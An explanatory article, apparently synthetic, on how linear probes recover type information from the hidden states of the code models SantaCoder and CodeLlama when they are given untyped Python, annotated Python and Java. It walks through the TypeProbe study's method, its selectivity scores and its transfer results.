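# Type information in code models: what probes trained on untyped code show

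## Types, untyped code and probes

A type is a category of values in a programming language, such as whole numbers, pieces of text or lists. According to the *Data model* chapter of Python's official reference, a type determines which values are possible and which operations work on them. A Python program can divide the number 12 by 3 and count the characters in the text "twelve", but trying to count the characters in the number 12 stops the program with an error.

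Code models, which are language models trained on program text, sometimes produce code that breaks such rules. *TypeProbe* (Gorgone and Carcassi, 2026) cites earlier work in which failed type checks made up nearly 94% of compilation errors in model-generated TypeScript. One way to find out how much information about types a model holds internally is to train a probe. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input and predicts some property, here the type of a value. Python code without written types makes a good test because the probe cannot succeed by detecting a type name in the text.

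### Types in Java and Python

Java is statically typed, which means every variable and expression has a type that is determined before the program runs (Oracle, *Types, Values, and Variables*, a chapter of the Java specification). The programmer usually writes a variable's type in its declaration. For example, `int n = 5;` declares a whole number called `n`. Since Java 10, the programmer can write `var` instead of a local variable's type if the declaration gives a starting value from which the compiler can infer the type (Marks, 2018, *Local Variable Type Inference*).

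In Python, types belong to objects, not variables. An object's type is fixed when the object is created, but a variable is only a name, so it can refer to a number on one line and a piece of text on the next. Programmers can state a type by adding an annotation, as in `n: int = 5`. *PEP 484* (van Rossum, Lehtosalo and Langa, 2014) sets the standard for these annotations and rules out ever making them mandatory. Python does not check them when the program runs, so `n: int = "five"` causes no error by itself. Programmers can check them by running a separate tool, such as mypy, over their source code. Under PEP 484, the checker should assume the most general type possible for a function without annotations, or skip the function.

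"Untyped code" means code without type annotations. The term is a little misleading because the values in such code still have types. In Python, `5` is an `int`, the type for whole numbers, whether or not anyone annotates it, and adding it to a piece of text fails either way.

### Evidence of types in untyped code

A reader can often work out the types in untyped code from what the program does. The following Python function adds up the lengths of some words and then adds one more number:

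```python
def total_length(words, extra):
    count = 0
    for word in words:
        count = count + len(word)
    return count + extra

n = total_length(["ash", "oak"], 5)
```

The most direct evidence comes from literals, which are values written directly in the code. Digits without a decimal point, such as `0` and `5`, make an int. Quotation marks make a str, Python's type for text, and square brackets make a list.

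Operations narrow the possible types further. The built-in function `len` returns the length of its argument, so `word` cannot be a number. The sum `count + extra` requires `extra` to be a number, but it could be an int or a float (a number with a fractional part). It could also be a bool (one of the truth values `True` and `False`), because Python treats bool as a subtype of int.

The function body also makes the type of the result depend on `extra`, so the function returns an int if `extra` is an int and a float if it is a float. But the body leaves the type of `words` open. It could be a list of strings, a list of lists, or a single string. A single string works because Python goes through it character by character, and each character is itself a string of length one. Only the call on the last line determines the types of the arguments. It passes a list of strings and an int, which makes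 `n` an int with the value 11.

The names in this program also correctly suggest types, text for `words` and a whole number for `count`. But Python's behavior doesn't depend on what a name suggests, so if a programmer replaces `words` with `prices` throughout, the result is still 11. Names are evidence of type only because programmers tend to choose fitting ones, and a model trained on their code could have learned that tendency along with the rules of the language.

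Lists need a further distinction. The types str, int, float and bool are base types. A list is a container, an object that holds references to other objects, and the type of the objects inside it is the element type. In "list of str", the container is the list and the element type is str. An annotation can give both at once:

```python
def total_length(words: list[str], extra: int) -> int:
```

Python's type for a list doesn't specify what the list contains. A list can hold any objects, so `[3, "oak"]` is legal, and Python reports its type as `list`. Van Rossum and colleagues introduced the notation for element types because a type checker has no general way to infer what a container holds. They also describe type erasure, which Python shares with Java. A programmer can create one object as a container of ints and another as a container of strings, but both objects have the same class when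 the program runs. "List of int" is therefore a category for programmers and type checkers more than for the running program.

In untyped code, the evidence that a value is a list and the evidence for its element type come from different places. In `["ash", "oak"]`, the brackets show that the value is a list, and the quotation marks show that its elements are strings. An empty list, `[]`, is still recognizable as a list, but its element type is undetermined until the program adds something to it. An operation such as `len` gives no evidence of the element type because it accepts both lists of ints and lists of strings.

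### Hidden states and fill-in-the-middle prompts

A language model works on tokens, short chunks of text such as a word, part of a name or a bracket. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. If H₀ stands for the initial vectors of all the tokens, the model computes

H₁ = Layer₁(H₀), H₂ = Layer₂(H₁),

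and so on up to the last layer. This is the design of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current code models. Each layer has two main parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there, so that the vector becomes a running sum, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The hidden state of a token at a given layer is the vector that the model holds for that token after that layer. From the hidden state of the last token at the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next.

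In a decoder-only transformer, the kind that most code generators use, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. At the word `words` in the first line of the function above, the only earlier information about the argument is the function's name. The call that settles the type comes at the bottom of the function, so it cannot influence that hidden state at any layer. Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, tested whether various models' hidden states reveal that a program uses the wrong variable. CodeGPT2, the only decoder-only code model in their comparison, did worse at this, and they suggest that the text to the left may not be enough for the task.

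A fill-in-the-middle prompt avoids this limit. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) cut training documents at random into a beginning, a middle and an end, moved the middle to the back, and marked the start of each piece with a special token. A decoder-only model trained on such documents learns to write the middle with both the beginning and the end in its input, without any change to its architecture. Bavarian and colleagues trained eight models, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without the rearranged documents. The two versions did equally well at left-to-right prediction on normal text, even when half of the training documents had been rearranged.

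Suppose the gap is the function's name in the last line of the example. The prompt then contains everything up to `n = `, a marker, the text `(["ash", "oak"], 5)`, and a final marker after which the model should produce `total_length`. At that final marker, the model has processed the whole program except the gap but has not yet produced the missing name. A hidden state at this point can reflect both the call's arguments and the function's definition. This makes it a good place for a probe on types, and Gorgone and Carcassi put theirs there.

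### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a tool for neural networks in general and compared it to a thermometer, since one can take readings at many places without disturbing the thing one measures. The probe takes a hidden state h and computes

p = softmax(Wh + b).

W is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer, and b holds one extra number for each answer. In a probe for types, each possible answer is a type. To score a type, the probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state by the corresponding weight in that type's row, adds up the products and then adds the type's entry in b. With eight types and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, W has 16,384 weights.

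The softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With only three types, scoring 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

To train the probe, researchers run the model over many programs whose types they know and collect the hidden states at one layer. They then keep the model frozen and adjust only W and b to lower the cross-entropy, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct type. In the example with three types, it is about 0.41 if the first type is correct and about 2.41 if the third is. Since the problem is convex, training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. The researchers then test the probe on programs it was not trained on, and repeat the procedure for each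 layer.

"Trained on untyped code" therefore describes the probe, not the model. Developers trained the model earlier on whatever code they had collected, which commonly includes languages with declared types. CodeBERT, one of the models in Troshin and Chirkova's study, was trained on six programming languages, including Java.

The probe is deliberately simple because a large classifier could infer the types itself from raw information about the tokens. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state. Alain and Bengio also explain why a deep layer can give a better reading than a shallow one even though no layer adds information about the input. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same image file as code numbers. The printout contains the same information, but a person could not quickly recognize the lion from it. Layers likewise change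 the form of the information, and in ResNet-50, an image classification network, the error of their probes fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The text of an untyped program already contains the evidence for its types, so a linear probe measures how far the model has turned that evidence into a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

Researchers first used such classifiers on natural language. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Researchers began probing code models around 2021, when *What do pre-trained code models know about code?* (2021) reported probes of four models.

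The closest precedent for probing types is work on syntax. In *AST-Probe*, Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022) tried to recover a program's entire abstract syntax tree, the diagram of how its statements and expressions nest, from a model's hidden states. On Python, their probe reached an F1 score of 0.75 for the best model and 0.37 for a model with randomly set layers. F1 combines how much of the tree the probe found with how many of its findings were right, and its maximum is 1. The middle layers gave the best results. The probe reached 0.68 for a model trained only on English text, so a fair part of what it picked up does not require training on code.

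Inferring types takes more than syntax. The tree for `count + extra` is the same whether `extra` is an int or a float, and which one it is may depend on a call many lines away. Troshin and Chirkova's results suggest some caution about probing for properties that go beyond syntax. Their linear probes could detect whether a variable had been declared where the program used it, but were barely better than a simple word count at separating correct solutions of a programming problem from wrong ones.

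Even if a probe can read types from untyped code, that is not enough to show that the model has a concept of type. If it had one, one would expect the same pattern in the hidden states to mark an int whether the evidence was a literal, an addition or a call, and to do so in another language or under a misleading name. One would also expect the pattern to affect the code the model writes. A probe's score cannot show whether it does, because, as Belinkov stresses, the probe is trained separately from the model and may find information that the model does not use in its own predictions.

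## How the TypeProbe experiment works

Gorgone and Carcassi tested whether a model's hidden states carry type information that the text doesn't spell out. They generated three sets of 90,000 short programs: one in Java, one in Python with type annotations and one in Python without them. All three sets implement the same underlying programs but state different amounts about their types. Because the researchers chose the types when they generated each program, they had labels even for the unannotated Python. Such labels would be hard to get for unannotated code from the internet. The drawback is that the programs are artificial. They range from one-line functions to functions with conditionals and loops.

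### Eight types and random names

The programs use four base types (`str`, `bool`, `int` and `float`) and lists of each. In Java, the base types are named `String`, `boolean`, `int` and `float`. A list is written as `["a", "b"]` in Python and `Arrays.asList("a", "b")` in Java, and list annotations use square brackets in Python and angle brackets in Java. Unlike the Python programs, the Java programs also need a class and a main function around the code.

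Gorgone and Carcassi chose names and literals at random, and did so separately for each of the three sets. A probe therefore can't succeed by learning that a certain name usually goes with a certain type, or by recognizing a Java program from the numbers in its Python version. The form of the literals remains, of course, so digits and quotation marks still give types away. (For a separate test, the researchers also made versions in which every name suggests a wrong type.)

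### The masked call

Each program defines two functions and then calls one of them, with a gap where the function's name should be. The two functions take different types of input, so the type of the argument decides which call is right. Here is the Python example from the paper, with a question mark in place of the gap:

```python
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1

def f_b(xs):
    return len(xs)

n = 30328
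y = f_?(n)
```

The text before the gap already includes `f_`, so the model has to choose between `a` and `b`. To choose correctly, it has to connect the `n` in the call to the line above, where the digits show that `n` is an int, and work out which function can take an int. `f_a` adds 1 to its argument, which works, while `f_b` takes the length of its argument, which would stop the program with an error. The missing letter is therefore `a`. Since `f_a` adds two ints, `y` is also an int.

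The Java version has the functions in the opposite order and a different number:

```java
class Main {
    static int f_a(String s) { return s.length(); }
    static int f_b(int x) { return x + 1; }
    static void main(String[] a) {
        int n = 666;
        int y = f_?(n);
    }
}
```

Gorgone and Carcassi train probes to predict three things about the masked call:

| Task | What the probe predicts | Possible answers | Python example | Java example |
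|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function choice | the function that belongs in the gap | 2 | `f_a` | `f_b` |
| Argument type | the type of `n` | 8 | int | int |
| Result type | the type of `y` | 8 | int | int |

The Java program contains all of this type information as text. The word `int` in front of `y` gives the result type a few tokens before the gap, as it does in the masked line of annotated Python, `y: int = f_?(n)`. A probe for the result type can do well on either kind of code if the model has just carried that word forward. Without annotations, the model can only infer the result type from the functions themselves.

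A probe can get the result type right without identifying which function belongs in the gap. Both functions in the example return an int, so the answer is int either way. Gorgone and Carcassi keep the three tasks separate partly to detect such cases. They also spread the combinations of input and output type evenly over the programs, because if most functions that took an int also returned one, a probe could predict the result type from the argument type alone.

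Even so, a probe could score well above chance with only part of the information. Suppose it can read both functions' return types from the hidden state, but not which function the program calls. If it picks one of the two types at random, it will pick the called function's type half the time, and when it picks the other function's type, it will still be right if the two types match. If the two return types are independent and all eight types are equally common, its accuracy will be 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/8, or about 56%. For the argument type, picking at random between the two functions' input types gives exactly 50%, because those types always differ. Guessing at random among all eight types would give 12.5%.

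A second complication is that unannotated programs may not always contain enough information to identify the right function. In Python, `x + 1` also works for a float or a bool, and `len` accepts any list as well as a string. The example is solvable because one function needs a number and the other needs something with a length. But if one function took an int and the other a float, both might run without error on an int, and nothing in the text would rule out the wrong one. The same problem arises with two functions that each take a list and return its length. Gorgone and Carcassi state that the different input types make the task solvable, but their outline of the generator doesn't explain how the function bodies distinguish such pairs without annotations. If some pairs can't be distinguished, no model can be expected to reach 100% accuracy at choosing functions in unannotated Python.

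### The two models and their training data

The experiment uses two open code models from 2023, SantaCoder-1.1B and CodeLlama-7B. Both are decoder-only transformers whose developers trained them to fill gaps.

| | SantaCoder-1.1B | CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.1 billion | 7 billion |
| Layers | 24 | 32 |
| Numbers in a hidden state | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Training on code | 236 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens, on top of Llama 2's training |
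| Chance that training turned a document into a fill-in-the-middle example | 50% | 90% |

Both models were already old and small compared with the leading systems when Gorgone and Carcassi published their study in July 2026, so the results may not carry over to newer models. The two models suit this kind of work because anyone can download them and record their hidden states.

BigCode, an open research collaboration, trained SantaCoder on Java, JavaScript and Python files from The Stack, a large collection of permissively licensed code (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, *SantaCoder*, 2023). The data contained 110 GB of Java, 83 GB of JavaScript and 76 GB of Python before the last round of filtering, which removed near-duplicates and files with very few or very many comments. In a test of reproducing a missing line of code exactly, the model succeeded for 62% of lines in Java and 44% in Python.

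Java was thus the largest part of SantaCoder's training data, and Java programs declare types nearly everywhere. The training data very likely contained many Python annotations too, although Ben Allal and colleagues don't count them. According to *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), The Stack draws on public GitHub repositories from 2015 to 2022. Annotations were common on GitHub by then. *ManyTypes4Py* (2021), a dataset gathered from GitHub in September 2020, contains 3.3 million type annotations from about 5,200 Python repositories. It was built to train and test type inference systems, so it isn't a representative sample and can't be used to estimate what share of Python code has annotations.

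CodeLlama's training data is harder to determine. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023), in *Code Llama*, started from Llama 2, a general language model already trained on some code, and trained it further on a mixture of 85% code, 8% text about code and 7% other text. They don't break the code down by programming language. Meta's *Introducing Code Llama, an AI Tool for Coding* (2023) lists Python and Java among the languages the model supports, so the mixture almost certainly included both. Meta's *CodeLlama 7b hf*, the model's information page, says the Code Llama models were trained between January and July 2023, about eight years after Python's standard for annotations.

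Fill-in-the-middle training may have given the models direct practice at inferring types. Both teams chose the gaps at random, so some gaps must have covered a declared type or an annotation. To fill such a gap, a model has to predict the type from the surrounding code. Rozière and colleagues list type inference among the uses of infilling.

The word "untyped" therefore applies only to the programs used to train a probe, because the models had probably seen many written types. If a probe succeeds on unannotated Python, the model may be applying to that code what it learned from code with types. Testing whether a model could learn about types without ever seeing one written down would require training it only on unannotated code, which Gorgone and Carcassi did not do.

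### Reading the hidden states

Gorgone and Carcassi record the hidden state after each layer at the final marker of the fill-in-the-middle prompt, just before the model produces the missing letter. The three tasks use the same hidden states and differ only in their labels.

Gorgone and Carcassi's initial setup for CodeLlama handled the final marker incorrectly. The marker should be a single special token, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists one for it in CodeLlama's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Instead, the marker reached the model as four tokens. CodeLlama had learned during training to start filling a gap after the special token, so it may not have treated the prompt as a gap to fill at all. Gorgone and Carcassi found the mistake after reviewers of the paper raised tokenization as a possible confounder. Correcting it improved the accuracy of CodeLlama's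 probes, though they don't say by how much. All the scores in the current version of the paper come from the corrected setup. The mistake did not affect SantaCoder.

### Training the probes

Each probe is linear and works on one layer of one model. The two models have 56 layers in total, which, with three tasks and three sets of training programs, makes 504 combinations.

Gorgone and Carcassi use ordinary training settings. They minimize cross-entropy with AdamW, a common optimization method, and go through the training programs 20 times. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, is 0.0001. A weight decay of 0.01 discourages large weights by pulling all weights toward zero. The probe processes 256 programs at a time for SantaCoder and 512 for CodeLlama. The researchers do not rescale the entries of the hidden states to a similar size beforehand.

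The researchers use four-fold cross-validation. They divide the programs into four parts, and each part serves once as the test set while the probe trains on the other three. They set aside a tenth of the training programs for validation. With 90,000 programs and equal parts, each round has 60,750 programs for training, 6,750 for validation and 22,500 for testing. After training, they keep the version that did best on the validation programs and run it on the test programs. The test programs are new to the probe, but they come from the same generator as the training programs, so many may closely resemble them.

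For each model, task and training set, the researchers pick the layer with the best result on validation programs and report its test scores. This is fairer than picking the layer with the best test score, because the highest of dozens of test scores would partly reflect luck. The chosen layers range from 11 to 13 in SantaCoder and from 13 to 18 in CodeLlama, around the middle of each model.

To test transfer, Gorgone and Carcassi run the finished probe on the other two kinds of code without retraining it or choosing a new layer. For example, SantaCoder's argument-type probe for unannotated Python reads layer 11, so it also reads layer 11 on Java. Another layer might transfer better, so a low transfer score doesn't rule out a shared representation elsewhere in the model.

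### From selectivity to accuracy

Gorgone and Carcassi report their results as selectivity. They train a second probe of the same design on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on random labels.

The selectivity score discounts the accuracy a probe could achieve by memorizing arbitrary labels. In this experiment, probes with random labels did no better than guessing, with accuracy close to 50% for the two possible functions and close to 12.5% for the eight possible types. Adding 50 points to a selectivity score for function choice, or 12.5 points to one for argument or result type, therefore gives the probe's approximate accuracy.

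| Selectivity | Accuracy, function choice | Accuracy, argument or result type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 25 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 40 | 90% | 52.5% |
| 50 | 100% | 62.5% |
| 62.5 | not possible | 75% |
| 87.5 | not possible | 100% |

A selectivity of 40 is therefore a strong result for function choice but a weak one for the result type. For the result type, it corresponds to 52.5% accuracy, slightly less than a probe could get by picking at random between the two functions' return types.

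Gorgone and Carcassi report a selectivity of 91 for CodeLlama's result-type probe, trained and tested on Java, which is above their own stated maximum of 87.5. Adding the 12.5 points expected by chance would make the accuracy 103.5%. The score could only be right if the probe with random labels had an accuracy of about 9% or less, well below chance. With 22,500 test programs in each round, luck would normally shift that accuracy by only a few tenths of a point.

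A typo in one cell of the table also seems unlikely, because the same row gives 80 for the programs with misleading names and a drop of 11, which agrees with 91. The paper offers no explanation. Java programs state the result type right before the gap, so near-perfect accuracy would not be surprising, and it seems reasonable to read the score as "close to 100%" without relying on the exact number.

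## What the probes recover from untyped Python

When Gorgone and Carcassi trained and tested probes on Python without annotations, the probes for argument type were correct about 97% of the time. The probes for result type were correct in slightly more than half of the programs, and the probes for function choice did only a little better than guessing.

| Task | Model | Selectivity | Approximate accuracy | Guessing | Best layer |
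|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument type | CodeLlama | 84 | 96.5% | 12.5% | 16 |
| Argument type | SantaCoder | 85 | 97.5% | 12.5% | 11 |
| Result type | CodeLlama | 44 | 56.5% | 12.5% | 18 |
| Result type | SantaCoder | 40 | 52.5% | 12.5% | 12 |
| Function choice | CodeLlama | 12 | 62% | 50% | 13 |
| Function choice | SantaCoder | 4 | 54% | 50% | 12 |

Gorgone and Carcassi treat selectivity as non-negligible above 30 for the two type tasks and above 20 for function choice. By that standard, the probes find a non-negligible signal for the result type in both models, but not for function choice. Model size makes little difference for the argument type. CodeLlama has about six times as many parameters as SantaCoder but scores a point lower.

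The three tasks require different amounts of work. In the Python example, the line `n = 30328` is enough to determine the argument type, but the choice of function and the result type also depend on the two functions.

### Argument type and the form of literals

The high argument-type scores may come from the probe detecting digits, quotes and brackets, which would not require the model to represent what an int is or which operations work on it. The form of a literal shows its type even when its value is random, and all eight types can be distinguished by checking whether there is a bracket and what the first item looks like.

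The probe, however, reads only the hidden state at the final marker, so the model must already have moved some information about the literal to that position. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) showed in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* that a transformer can learn to do this. They trained a small model from scratch on 17-line programs in a Python-like syntax. Each line but the last sets a variable equal to a digit or to another variable, and the model must give the value of the variable named on the last line. That variable may be up to four assignments away from its digit. The trained model was right on more than 99.9% of new programs.

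Wu and colleagues traced the digit's path by replacing hidden states with those from a copy of the program that contained a different digit, then checking whether the model answered with the new digit. In many programs, the digit moved along the chain of assignments line by line to the end. All the values in these programs are digits, so the model could carry them forward without distinguishing types.

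Wu and colleagues also found that the model took a shortcut. Early in training, it often answered with the digit on the first line, and an early layer of the finished model still sent that digit straight to the end of many programs. SantaCoder and CodeLlama might take a shortcut too. The published Python example assigns only one variable before the call, so a model could find the right literal without matching the `n` in the assignment to the `n` in the call. Longer programs may be harder to solve this way, but Gorgone and Carcassi don't give separate scores for them.

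*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) provides weak evidence against the simplest version of the rival explanation, that the probe recognizes individual tokens. Its linear probes identified a token from its hidden state most easily in the earliest layers and least easily around the middle of the model, where the argument-type probes perform best. The evidence is weak because those probes had to identify the exact token at the same position, whereas a type probe only has to detect what kind of token appeared on an earlier line.

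A better test would use arguments whose type doesn't match the form of any literal. For example, `n` is a float after `n = 7 / 2`, although both literals are ints, and an int after `n = int("5")`, although the only literal is a string. If the probe still gave the right type, it would have to be using more than punctuation and digits. Gorgone and Carcassi report no such test, so the 97% score is compatible with both explanations.

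### Result type

The result type is a harder test because `y` has no literal of its own. For example, `len(xs)` returns an int even though the call contains no digits. The function's body doesn't always determine the result type either, since the type of `x + 1` depends on the type of `x`.

Accuracy is about 40 points lower for the result type than for the argument type in CodeLlama, and about 45 points lower in SantaCoder. Chen, Guo and colleagues (*From Brewing into Resolution*, 2026) found a similar gap when they probed 16 models, including CodeLlama, for the single-digit values that short Python programs compute. In one set of programs, functions and containers passed a value along unchanged, and the best layer's probe was right 94.2% of the time on average. In another set, the functions also changed the value, and the average fell to 63.3%. These probes predicted values instead of types,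 so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but both studies fit the idea that a linear probe can easily read what a model has copied forward and has more trouble with what the model must compute.

The result-type scores show that the hidden states contain some information about the functions. The scores are 40 to 44 points above chance, and the argument type alone can't account for this because the dataset balances input and output types. The information must come from elsewhere in the program, most likely from the function bodies.

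Both probes are close to 56% accuracy, which a probe could reach by reading both functions' return types and picking one at random. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model has worked out which function applies. But a probe would also reach 56% if the model had worked out the result in half of the programs and the probe guessed among the eight types in the rest.

Separate scores for programs where both functions return the same type and programs where the return types differ would help tell these cases apart. A probe that reads both return types should be right almost every time in the first group and about half the time in the second. If the model instead computes the result in some programs and not in others, there is no particular reason to expect such a large difference between the groups. Gorgone and Carcassi give only the overall scores.

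### Function choice

It may seem odd that a probe can read the argument type almost perfectly and yet barely predict the function, given that the argument type determines which function is right. The reason is that a linear probe can't compare two types by itself. Suppose there were only two types, int and str, and the hidden state contained the argument's type and the first function's input type as two separate pieces of information:

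| Argument | Input of the first function | Right function |
|---|---|---|
| int | int | first |
| int | str | second |
| str | int | second |
| str | str | first |

A linear probe can only give each piece of information a weight and add the results. But an int argument goes with the first function in one row and the second in another, so the argument's type alone is not evidence for either function. The same is true of the first function's input type. If the four cases are equally common, the weights that minimize the probe's cross-entropy are zero, and the probe does no better than chance. Adding more types doesn't change this. A probe for function choice can succeed only if the model has already compared the types and stored the result in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

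Function choice therefore tests a model's use of types more strictly than argument type does, and the results on untyped code are poor. SantaCoder's four-point margin over chance is probably not luck, since the standard error for 22,500 test programs is only about a third of a point. But the margin is tiny, and a slight imbalance in how often each function is correct could produce it.

Programs that don't contain enough information to identify the function could also lower the score. If a share q of the programs were ambiguous in this way and the probe was right on all the others, its accuracy would be 1 − q/2. About 76% of the programs would have to be ambiguous to explain the CodeLlama probe's 62% accuracy, and 92% to explain SantaCoder's 54%. Ambiguity may explain some of the errors, but it could explain all of them only if it affected most of the dataset. The probe itself doesn't seem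 to be the main problem either, because the same CodeLlama probe reaches about 79% on code with written types.

These results don't show that the models would choose the wrong function, because Gorgone and Carcassi don't report which function the models put in the gap. Both models can fill gaps, so counting their correct answers would be easy. Without that count, we can't tell whether the probe misses a choice that the model makes correctly or the model can't solve the task.

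The model and the probe perform slightly different tasks. The model produces a name, which it computes from a weighted sum of the entries in its last hidden state after rescaling them, while the probe predicts which of the two candidates is right. If the candidates were always called `f_a` and `f_b`, as in the published examples, and the model reliably chose the right letter, then a linear probe on the last layer should be able to read the choice almost as well. But Gorgone and Carcassi randomized names, and they don't say whether the candidates always keep the same two letters. If the letters vary, the model could produce the right one every time even if no fixed set of weights could tell the two candidates apart.

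Linear probes can miss what a model will answer. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a linear probe predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, to multiple-choice questions with 31.85% accuracy. A probe that combined the hidden states of many tokens reached 87.98%. The comparison with SantaCoder and CodeLlama is imperfect, because DeepSeek-R1 still had text to write before its answer, whereas they have to produce the function's name immediately after the final marker. Any information they use for the name must reach that position by the last layer.

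A probe can also be right when the model is wrong. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, another code model, and measured the share of programs in which the answer reached a form that the model's remaining layers could decode and the model then answered correctly. When they increased the number of nested functions from one to three, this share fell from 61.1% to 2.5%, even though a linear probe first found the correct answer at a similar depth. The argument-type score therefore can't replace the missing count of correct answers.

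### Differences between layers

The type probes do best in the middle and somewhat later layers. Gorgone and Carcassi report peaks at layers 11 to 16 of 24 in SantaCoder and 14 to 18 of 32 in CodeLlama. For untyped code, the result type peaks slightly after the argument type, by one layer in SantaCoder and two in CodeLlama. One would expect this order if the model first identifies the argument's type and then uses it to infer the result type. But the difference is small, and a probe may be able to read the type at an earlier layer than the one where it scores highest.

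Probes trained on untyped code score lower in the last layers, while the scores of probes trained on Java or annotated Python stay relatively stable as long as the names aren't misleading.

Linear probes commonly do worse toward a model's last layers, and not only when they probe for types. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed ten language models for 58 properties of words, such as how concrete a word is or how positive its emotional tone is. The last layer never gave the best result. In the five decoder-only models, fewer than 1% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the model. *Layer by Layer* (2025) likewise found that an intermediate layer did better than the last one on nearly every task, and that the best layer was often around the middle.

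The model may still have the type information in late layers, where the probes score lower, but in a form that a weighted sum can't pick out. Some of the drop could also occur because the researchers trained the probes with the same learning rate at every layer and didn't rescale the hidden states. But the same settings produced stable scores for code with written types, so they are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

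On untyped code, the function-choice probes do best at layer 12 in SantaCoder and layer 13 in CodeLlama, close to the argument-type peak or before it, and even there they are barely above chance. The function choice doesn't become easier to read as the argument type fades in the later layers, though one might expect it to if the type faded because the model no longer needed it after choosing the function. If the later layers do turn the argument type into a choice of function, they don't store that choice in a form these probes can read.

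## What transfer to annotated code shows

Gorgone and Carcassi also ran each trained probe, without retraining, on the other two kinds of code. A probe passes this test only if the same weights pick out type information in the hidden states from both the code it was trained on and the new code. It can fail even if both sets of hidden states contain that information. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), which swaps probes between two artificial languages, states the condition as a requirement that the hidden states represent the shared information in shared coordinates.

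The table gives selectivity, so adding 12.5 to a score gives the approximate accuracy.

| Task | Trained on | CodeLlama: untyped Python | CodeLlama: annotated Python | CodeLlama: Java | SantaCoder: untyped Python | SantaCoder: annotated Python | SantaCoder: Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument type | Untyped Python | 84 | 83 | 47 | 85 | 86 | 73 |
| Argument type | Annotated Python | 82 | 86 | 61 | 73 | 86 | 48 |
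| Argument type | Java | 73 | 77 | 87 | 64 | 68 | 87 |
| Result type | Untyped Python | 44 | 74 | 45 | 40 | 54 | 53 |
| Result type | Annotated Python | 20 | 83 | 84 | 17 | 79 | 77 |
| Result type | Java | 4 | 45 | 91 | 15 | 70 | 83 |

For the argument type, every probe transfers to some extent, and the lowest score, 47, means about 60% accuracy. For the result type, transfer depends heavily on its direction. Probes trained on untyped Python score 74 and 54 on annotated Python and 45 and 53 on Java. Probes trained on annotated Python score only 20 and 17 on untyped code, and those trained on Java score 4 and 15. A score of 4 means about 16.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

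Gorgone and Carcassi conclude that written types appear to align with a signal a probe can already recover from untyped code. They consider the transfer from untyped Python to Java particularly informative because the probe's training programs contain no annotations. But a probe can also transfer for less interesting reasons, and those reasons differ between the two tasks.

### Argument type and literals

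In annotated Python, the line `n = 30328` becomes `n: int = 30328`. The digits are still there, so a probe trained on untyped code can keep using whatever trace the literal leaves and ignore the annotation. The scores fit this explanation, since they barely change from untyped to annotated code (84 to 83 in CodeLlama and 85 to 86 in SantaCoder). This shows that annotations don't disrupt the signal, but not that they contribute to it. Literals can also explain why probes trained on annotated code still score 82 and 73 on untyped code.

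Java is a harder test because its lists have no square brackets and its truth values are `true` and `false` instead of `True` and `False`. Suppose a probe recognized lists only by their opening bracket, so that on Java it got every base type right and every list wrong. With eight equally common types, it would be right half the time, for a selectivity of 37.5. SantaCoder's probe has a selectivity of 73, or about 85.5% accuracy. Even if it made no mistakes on base types, it must have classified roughly 71% of the lists correctly. For CodeLlama's probe, with a selectivity of 47, the same calculation gives only 19%.

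SantaCoder's probe therefore responds to more than the bracket. It may still respond to something superficial, since both notations put commas between the items and the items look much the same. The Java programs also name the type in the declaration. Gorgone and Carcassi don't report a test that separates these cues. One such test could use Java lists with a single item, which have no commas.

The easier direction of transfer also differs between the two models. CodeLlama's probes score higher from Java to untyped Python (73) than from untyped Python to Java (47), while SantaCoder's score lower (64 against 73). Annotations in the training programs don't have a consistent effect either. In SantaCoder, the probe trained on untyped Python scores 73 on Java and the one trained on annotated Python only 48, although both read layer 11. In CodeLlama, where both read layer 16, the probe trained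 on annotated Python scores higher on Java (61 against 47). With two models, it's hard to say what causes these differences.

### The result type and the word before the call

Copying is the main rival explanation for how well probes predict the result type, because annotated Python and Java both state this type just before the gap. It could account for most of the scores of 79 to 91 that probes reach when trained and tested on the same kind of typed code.

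There is good evidence that language models' hidden states contain such copies. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) made versions of math questions that differ in a single token and examined the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. A probe that compared the versions identified the changed digit far more often than chance in all four models. In Ouro-1.4B, a small model that runs its layers several times, it also identified a color word in an irrelevant sentence at least 99% of the time. Merin concludes that a probe for a value the model supposedly computed may just be reading the inputs.

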